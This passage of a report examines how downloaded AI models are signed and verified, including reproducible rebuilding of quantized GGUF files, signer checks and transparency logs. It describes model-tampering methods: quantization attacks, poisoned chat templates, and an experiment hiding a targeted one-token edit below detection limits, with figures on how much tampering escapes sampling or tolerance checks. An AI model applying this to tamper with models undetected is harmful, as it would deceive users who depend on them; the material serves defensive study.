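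Hugging Face itself may have caused some of the failures. An outside researcher can't tell whether a missing key never existed, was never published or was hard to find. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported that the site marked some commits as verified, but the same check failed on the user's own computer because the public keys weren't available. A staff member replied that the site had no feature for sharing public keys.

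Even a usable commit signature covers less than an OMS signature, because it shows only who made one set of changes, and unsigned changes can come before or after it. These surveys describe Hugging Face before OMS existed, so they are weak evidence of how many releases are signed now.

The findings about why developers sign are more useful today. Where a site required signatures, nearly every package had one. News of major attacks and new security standards had no visible effect on signing, but developers who had signed once tended to continue. This suggests that a hub could increase signing far more by building it into the upload process than by warning people about fake models. However, the comparison wasn't a randomized experiment, and people who upload models may differ from Java programmers.

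### Software that checks signatures

A signature helps only if someone checks it, and the software that runs models rarely checks signatures by default. Nvidia's NIM software, for example, automatically compares checksums when it downloads a model, but Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate task for the user.

Large organizations often run models on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers. Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that checking a model's signature when Kubernetes systems download it was still a manual step. An add-on from the Sigstore project can check models before they start, but an administrator has to install it and select the programs it applies to. Kliukovkin's proposal to build the check into KServe, a popular model-serving platform, was still under review.

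One possible objection to signing models is that it takes too long. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors compute checksums too slowly if a company has to sign and check the biggest models, some of which exceed a terabyte, after every change. It proposes using graphics processors and recomputing checksums only for the parts that changed.

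Kliukovkin's measurements show that verification can add little time for someone who only wants to run a finished model. Downloading 140 GB took about 37 minutes. Computing the checksum during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, because the processor worked faster than the data arrived. Computing it afterwards added about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself, but this time doesn't grow with the size of the model.

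So the delay is mostly a matter of design. A laptop user with a 5 GB conversion would hardly notice it either way.

### Signing by default

Sigstore recommends that every developer's training system sign its models automatically. The strongest reason is that a missing signature would then be suspicious. Today, an attacker who removes a signature leaves a repository that looks like most others. If nearly every official release were signed, download software could refuse unsigned copies without blocking many legitimate ones.

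Default signing would also make honest mirrors more useful. A user could download Granite from any site and check that IBM signed it. CoSAI claims that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a distributor altering a model, but this is true only if users check for the right signer. That check would have exposed a wrapper like SourceForge's.

A system that signs every upload also signs uploads from fake accounts. This weakens the claim in OpenSSF's case study that Kaggle's system would end the guessing about whether a model came from Meta or a fake account. The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, came from an account called Open-OSS, and automatic signing would have given it a valid signature from Open-OSS. Users could already see that name on the page, and a "signed" badge might have made them less careful.

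This objection is convincing against a plain badge, but much weaker against software that checks for a specific signer. A program could store the official signers of well-known models, or record who signed the last version and stop if the signer changes. An impostor's valid signature would then fail the check. Somebody would have to maintain the list of official signers, and users of a new or little-known model would still have to decide for themselves whether to trust the signer.

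The security of a signature also depends on who controls the signing login. In Kaggle's prototype, someone who takes over an uploader's account can sign as that uploader, and so could a dishonest hub. Schorlemmer and colleagues describe the same weakness in software sites that sign for developers, since users can't detect changes the site makes before signing. IBM's arrangement is safer because its signing login is separate from its Hugging Face account. Someone who broke into the Hugging Face account could replace the model but couldn't sign it as IBM.

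Automatic signing by the hub is still the easier way to cover small developers and volunteers, most of whom will never set up a company login. It would stop outsiders from altering their files unnoticed, but users would depend on the hub and on the security of the uploader's account.

### Signatures on conversions

A valid signature from the expected person shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the signer is honest or careful. Google adds that the developer's training systems must also be secure, because a signature made after an attacker has altered the model protects the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, which makes it harder for an insider to change the model in between.

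The developer's signature doesn't match a converted model, so CoSAI says whoever converts the model must sign the new version. A volunteer's signature would help regular users notice an impostor or a stolen account, if the volunteer signed with a login separate from the hub. But it wouldn't show that the conversion was faithful.

A proposed internet standard, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), tries to connect the conversion to its source through a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each answer the model gives. For a quantized model, the record would contain the checksums of the original and converted weights, the quantization method, the version of the conversion tool and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Software would reject a conversion with unusually large errors.

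The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit one, and a submission does not mean the IETF supports it. The first version, from March 2026, was due to expire on 2 October. Liu and Tsai cite a second version from August, which would expire by the end of February 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

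Limits on rounding errors would catch a crude substitution, but probably not the quantization attacks that Egashira and colleagues tested, in which the conversion is done correctly. Sharif's draft cites 88.7% as the success rate of such attacks, but that number is apparently the largest gap in code security that Egashira and colleagues found, in percentage points.

The person who converts the model also writes the record, so a dishonest converter can enter the official model's checksum beside a file made from something else. The signature would show who made that claim, but someone would have to repeat the conversion to check it.

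## Rebuilding converted models to check them

Neither the developer's signature nor the volunteer's can show that a conversion is faithful, so somebody has to repeat the conversion from the official weights and check whether it produces the same file.

### Reproducible builds

Ordinary software has a similar problem. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into the binary file that users install. Someone could add a backdoor during compilation, and nobody would find it by reading the source.

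A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source gets the same bytes. An outsider can then compile the program and compare the result with the distributed file. Liu and Tsai use Debian, a Linux distribution, to show what a decade of work on this has achieved. Debian's test system builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions, and over 96% of the packages in its "bookworm" release for ordinary PCs come out identical.

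Many of the differences that stop a build from being reproducible are incidental, such as timestamps, folder names and the order of files, and programmers can standardize these. Where the build environment affects the result, Debian records it so that others can recreate it.

Converting a model is easier to reproduce on a single machine, since it is arithmetic on a fixed set of numbers. Liu and Tsai ran 16 combinations of computer, program build and file format ten times each, and each combination produced the same file all ten times. But the file can differ when somebody else repeats the conversion on a different computer.

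### What 198 popular repositories disclose

Liu and Tsai define the independent verifiability rate as the share of conversions that an outsider can rebuild exactly from what the converter disclosed. To measure it, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weight file, which left 198 from 61 publishers. The researchers read the header of one file from each repository, along with the model card, and looked for four things:

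1. the full-precision weights
2. the version of the program that quantized them
3. the importance matrix, if the converter used one
4. the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings behind that program

No repository disclosed all four, so the rate was 0 of 198.

| What the repository provides | Repositories out of 198 |
|---|---:|
| All four inputs | 0 |
| Obtainable weights and importance matrix, counting weights in the base model's repository | 148 |
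| The same, but with full-precision weights in the repository itself | 111 |
| The llama.cpp version, stated in the model card | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or rounding setting used for the conversion | 0 |

The zero rate makes the problem look worse than it is. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a repository could pass only if a volunteer had described it elsewhere. The rate also measures what repositories recorded, not the results of trying to rebuild their files. Liu and Tsai later rebuilt three of the 198 sampled files exactly by trying likely build settings, and nobody knows how many others could be rebuilt this way.

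The count of 148 is probably too high. For a fine-tuned model, the listed base model may be the parent rather than the weights the volunteer converted. A converter can also remove the record of an importance matrix, and the file would then be counted as having none.

Comparing the 0% with Debian's 96% would be misleading, because Debian counts builds that came out the same, while Liu and Tsai count repositories with complete records. Liu and Tsai's rebuilding trial is closer to Debian's test.

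### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai chose four Qwen models converted by bartowski, the volunteer whose Gemma 4 conversion was discussed earlier, and tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each. bartowski publishes the full-precision GGUF file, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp version, which is more than most converters do.

Even so, following the model card, which left out two things, reproduced only one of the eight files, the 8-bit version of Qwen2.5 7B.

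Rebuilding a converted model requires knowing the format of each tensor, which the model card may not give. "Q4_K_M" names a mixture in which most tensors get about 4 bits per weight and some get more. For the three Qwen3.5 models, bartowski changed the standard mixture by keeping some tensors at 32 bits and storing others at 5, 6 or 8 bits. The card still lists only "Q4_K_M", but the GGUF file lists the format of every tensor, so a rebuilder can copy the formats from there.

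The other was a compiler setting that affects rounding. The table shows how many of the 335 tensors in the 4-bit Qwen3.5 0.8B file matched under different conditions. "Fused arithmetic" is the rounding setting, and x86 is the processor family in most Windows and Linux PCs.

| Computer and setting | Following the card | With the recipe added |
|---|---:|---:|
| ARM (Apple M4), default setting | 140 | 193 |
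| ARM (Apple M4), fused arithmetic off | 260 | 335 |
| x86, either setting | 260 | 335 |

With the recipe, the right setting and bartowski's published importance matrix, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on ARM. The two extra failures on ARM occurred because one tensor in each file had some blocks containing only zeros, which the two kinds of processor stored with different codes. The models would behave identically, but their checksums would not match.

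The remaining failure, the 4-bit Qwen2.5 7B file, is more serious. It came from an older llama.cpp release, and compiling that release adapted it to the machine's processor. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best matched 170 of 339 tensors. This suggests only that they couldn't recreate bartowski's setup, not that the file was tampered with. Many older conversions may be impossible to verify for the same reason.

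In further tests, following the model card alone reproduced none of bartowski's 23 versions of Qwen3.5 0.8B, but adding the recipes reproduced all 23. The same was true of the 4-bit version of an IBM Granite model. All these files came from one unusually open volunteer, so the success rate for other people's conversions could be much lower.

Liu and Tsai also tested the step before quantization, in which the volunteer packs the developer's files into a 16-bit GGUF file. They tried this with one model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and their file matched bartowski's exactly. A rebuilder can therefore sometimes start from the developer's own release instead of trusting the volunteer's 16-bit file.

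### Why the importance matrix has to be published

Even if a volunteer names the sample text, others may not be able to recompute the importance matrix exactly. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the text that bartowski's card links to. Their matrix had the same number of entries and covered the same number of tokens, but none of the 186 entries had exactly the same values. The typical difference was about 0.006%.

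Although that difference is small, quantizing the model with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. The results also differed between ARM and x86, and turning off fused arithmetic had no effect on ARM. Nobody has found a setting that makes the matrix reproducible, so the converter has to publish the matrix itself, and a rebuilder needs its checksum to confirm that they have the right one.

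### How a compiler setting changes the weights

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Many processors can also multiply and add in one fused step, which rounds only once. Compilers may use the fused step even if the programmer didn't request it, a practice called floating-point contraction.

For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to work out 1.23 × 4.56 + 0.0055. The exact product is 5.6088.

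- **Separate steps:** the computer rounds the product to 5.61, adds 0.0055 to get 5.6155, and rounds that to 5.62.
- **Fused step:** the computer adds 0.0055 to the exact product to get 5.6143, and rounds that to 5.61.

Real programs keep far more digits, so the difference is tiny. It still matters in k-quants, because the program tries several scales for each block. If two are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can decide which one the program picks. A different scale can change the stored codes, as happened in the earlier four-weight example when 0.049 replaced 0.05.

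Whether the compiler fuses these operations by default depends on the computer. In the builds Liu and Tsai tested, it did so on an Apple machine but not on an x86 Linux machine. Two honest volunteers could therefore use the same weights, recipe and llama.cpp version and still produce different files. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5 1.5B, about 0.22% of the weights differed.

Liu and Tsai compared four formats across the two machines. Only the 8-bit format, which doesn't search for a scale, matched. With fused arithmetic turned off, all four matched.

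The same problem has occurred in other software. Apple's compiler began fusing operations by default in version 14, and 3GPP's *Resolve #883 "Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour"* describes how this changed the output of an audio codec that was supposed to be exact to the bit. The programmers fixed it with the same compiler setting. *Reproducible floating-point results*, a proposal for the C++ programming language, gives the example of a bank that approves a set of figures on one platform and then gets different ones on another.

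Turning off fused arithmetic in llama.cpp seems to have a negligible effect on quality. Liu and Tsai found that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a 0.06% increase that could easily be chance. They tested only one small model in one format.

### Has llama.cpp adopted the fix?

A GitHub user called theadamdanielsson had already traced the problem to fused arithmetic and, in July 2026, proposed turning it off in llama.cpp's quantization code (pull request 25353). The pull request was still open in September, according to Liu and Tsai.

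The project has since published a major release, announced on 13 November in ggml-org's *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026). The overview in ggml-org's *Release v1.0.0*, which covers the underlying software library, mentions the removal of old functions, support for an 8-bit number format and speed improvements, but not reproducible quantization. The changelog of llama-cpp-ex, a package that connects llama.cpp to another programming language, summarizes llama.cpp's updates, and its October entries don't mention reproducible quantization either. Neither document lists every change, so this is weak evidence that llama.cpp has not added it.

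The maintainers don't seem opposed to the idea. In January 2025 they accepted a related change, *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* (bmwiedemann, 2025), which helps Linux distributions compile llama.cpp itself reproducibly. That change lets people check the program, but two untampered copies can still produce different model files.

Volunteers can already compile llama.cpp with fused arithmetic off and record that setting and the llama.cpp version in the model card. They would need to record the version even if the setting became the default, because the quantization code changes between releases.

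### How much tampering honest differences can hide

If honest rebuilds don't match exactly, a checker might accept small differences and look only for suspicious ones. Liu and Tsai tested how well this works.

The researchers compared each change with the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor, a measure of how widely those weights vary. Honest changes were small, with a median of 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a stored 4-bit code by one moved a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much. The researchers therefore flagged any file in which too many weights had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

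The right limit depends on which computers an honest converter might have used. Allowing for the five pairs of build environments in the main test meant accepting files in which up to 0.19% of weights differed by that much. An attacker could then change almost 0.2% of the weights, spread evenly through the model, without exceeding the limit, or about two million edits in the 1.5B model. A checker who knew which two environments were involved could reduce the number of possible edits to about 200,000.

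They also checked the largest single change in the file, which catches an attacker who makes a few big edits. The results of both tests on several kinds of tampering are below.

| Edit to the 4-bit Qwen2.5 1.5B file | Result |
|---|---|
| One-step changes spread evenly | Hidden up to about 0.2% of weights |
| One weight moved as far as its code allows | Detected |
| One-step changes only where a step is very small | Hidden up to 0.43% of the 4-bit weights, about 4.7 million |
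| Every 4-bit block's scale raised by 0.5% | Hidden, with perplexity 0.29% higher |
| Every 4-bit block's scale raised by 2% | Detected, and the model stopped working |
| Small changes to one token's numbers | Hidden, and changed the answer in two of three tests |

The last edit is the most worrying because it targeted a particular answer. The model has a row of numbers for each token that helps determine how likely the model is to write it. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by changing a single row, and every change was small enough to pass for ordinary rounding. Another attempt, with "two plus two equals", failed, so changes this small to one row aren't always enough.

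The test shows that the number of edits is a poor guide to their effect, a problem that requiring an exact match avoids. However, the test changed only one word in one sentence, which is far short of a working backdoor.

### Checking a random sample

Another way to save work is to rebuild only some blocks of the file, chosen at random. Suppose the file has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and the checker rebuilds k. The chance of finding at least one altered block is

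P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible sample, and the top counts the samples that contain only untouched blocks. The formula assumes that the honest result is unique, so that a mismatch always means tampering.

For a file with a million blocks and a 95% chance of detection, the checker would need roughly this many:

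| Altered blocks | Blocks to rebuild |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Sampling works well for detecting widespread tampering, such as a file made from a different model, but it can easily miss a small, deliberate edit. The edit that made "hot" the opposite of "hot" in Qwen2.5 1.5B changed one token's row, whose 1,536 weights fill six blocks of 256. A checker would have to rebuild about 39% of the model to have a 95% chance of finding it.

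The checker also has to know that the source weights for each sampled block belong to the official release. A checksum of the whole release can confirm this only after the checker has downloaded all of it, about 14 GB for a model with seven billion weights. At that point it makes more sense to rebuild the whole file than to check samples.

### Faithful conversions that don't work

An exact match shows that a conversion is faithful, but the converted model may still be useless. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 downloads from Ollama's official library that were meant to be able to write code. On HumanEval+, a standard set of 164 programming problems, six of the downloads solved none and another solved only six.

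All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of small models: four of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, two of Llama 3.2 1B and one of Phi-3.5-mini. They ran without crashing or showing an error. When asked for a one-line function to measure the length of a piece of text, the 2-bit Qwen model produced strings of unrelated words. A 3-bit version wrote a fluent introduction and the first lines of the function, but left out the code that measures the length.

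Patodiya rebuilt five of the files from the original weights to check for tampering or damaged uploads. All five matched in every tensor. For Phi-3.5-mini, Patodiya had to copy the file's own mixture of formats, because llama.cpp's standard mixture had changed. Patodiya didn't rebuild the two Llama files, whose original weights require accepting a licence, so the cause of those failures is unknown.

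Whoever converted the five files hadn't used an importance matrix, and adding one at least partly fixed four of them. The 2-bit Qwen model went from solving no problems to between 106 and 113, compared with 132 for Ollama's 4-bit version. Two of the 3-bit Qwen versions and Phi-3.5-mini also improved substantially, but the third 3-bit Qwen version never solved more than 30.

Leaving out the matrix doesn't always break a model. Ollama's low-bit versions of the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B were also made without one, and they worked. Nobody could have predicted the failures from the recipe alone, so checking a converted model requires running it.

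An importance matrix can make a low-bit model usable, but Liu and Tsai couldn't recompute it, so files made without one are easier to verify. Patodiya's exact matches included the four low-bit 1.5B files and the five broken ones, and required no help from Ollama. Converters who publish the matrix can keep its benefit to the model while making the file easier to verify.

An earlier version of Patodiya's study described the Qwen and Phi files as defective conversions after comparing them with bartowski's working files. But bartowski had used an importance matrix, so the comparison was between two legitimate conversion methods. Anyone who checks a conversion against another volunteer's version could make the same mistake and wrongly accuse someone of tampering.

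Testing whether a model works takes much less work than rebuilding it. Patodiya's quick test has 15 programming tasks and takes about 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. None of the 66 models that passed it and were then tested further turned out to be broken. A quick test wouldn't reveal a backdoor, though. Ollama's library was still serving the five rebuilt files in October 2026, two months after the first test.

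### Manifests, rebuilders and a public log

Few users will ever rebuild a model. Checking the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, would mean downloading source weights more than three times its size. And anyone who has done that can simply keep the file they have just made, without needing the volunteer's copy at all. Rebuilding makes sense mainly when a few people do it on behalf of everyone else, which is what Liu and Tsai propose:

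1. The converter signs a manifest of everything that went into the file. It gives checksums for the source weights and importance matrix, the recipe for each tensor, the llama.cpp version and build settings, and the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata.
2. Independent rebuilders repeat the conversion and compare the result with the distributed file.
3. They sign their results and publish them in a transparency log, so nobody can quietly remove a bad one.
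4. Users, or their software, look up the results for the file they have downloaded.

This differs from the signed releases described earlier because outsiders can test the manifest's claim. A dishonest converter can still sign a false manifest, but one honest person who rebuilds the model can expose it.

ggufpacker, a tool by the same GitHub user who proposed the llama.cpp fix, already does part of this. It packages the inputs for a conversion and publishes the results of rebuilding it on different machines. It works for new files made with the fix. It can also reproduce older 8-bit versions exactly, but most older k-quants need a file of corrections and don't qualify as verified.

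Liu and Tsai say adopting all this would take engineering work but don't estimate how much. Quantization with llama.cpp runs on an ordinary processor, so rebuilders wouldn't need expensive graphics cards. If each of the 198 popular repositories had 23 versions, as bartowski's Qwen3.5 0.8B does, checking them all would take about 4,500 rebuilds. That seems manageable for a hub or a well-funded volunteer group. Checking every GGUF repository on Hugging Face would be a far larger job, and converters would first have to publish the missing inputs.

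Rebuilders would also have to compare more than the weights. Liu and Tsai compared only tensors in their trial, because llama.cpp records in the metadata where the importance matrix was stored on the converter's computer, which would make files from honest converters differ. Comparing only tensors was reasonable for studying quantization, but as a security check it would miss both tricks that Düzgün found in real attacks.

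| Problem | Comparing tensors only | Comparing the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| The converter altered the weights | Detected | Detected |
| The converter added instructions to the chat template | Missed | Detected if the rebuilder takes the template from the developer |
| Someone added a program after the last tensor | Missed | Detected |
| The converter chose a harmful importance matrix | Missed | Missed |
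| The source weights were malicious | Missed | Missed |

The condition in the second row matters because a converter's full-precision GGUF file also contains a template. If a rebuilder starts from that file, any poisoned template in it will carry over to the rebuilt version and match. Starting from the developer's release avoids this. To compare whole files, rebuilders would also have to agree on how to treat the stored file location, for example by blanking it out.

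Rebuilding does not help with the case in the last row, because every honest conversion of weights like those Egashira and colleagues prepared would match the rebuilt copy and still misbehave. A log full of matches might even make such a model look safer than it is. Similarly, the manifest shows which importance matrix the converter used, but not whether it was a sensible choice.

Where rebuilding isn't possible, Liu and Tsai suggest secure hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Users would have to trust the hardware's maker and would still need to know that the program was sound. Malicious source weights would get past this check as well.

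Developers could make much of this rebuilding unnecessary by publishing the small versions themselves. IBM does this for some Granite models, and its *gguf* describes the automated process that converts, tests and uploads them. Outsiders would need to rebuild these versions only to check IBM's work.
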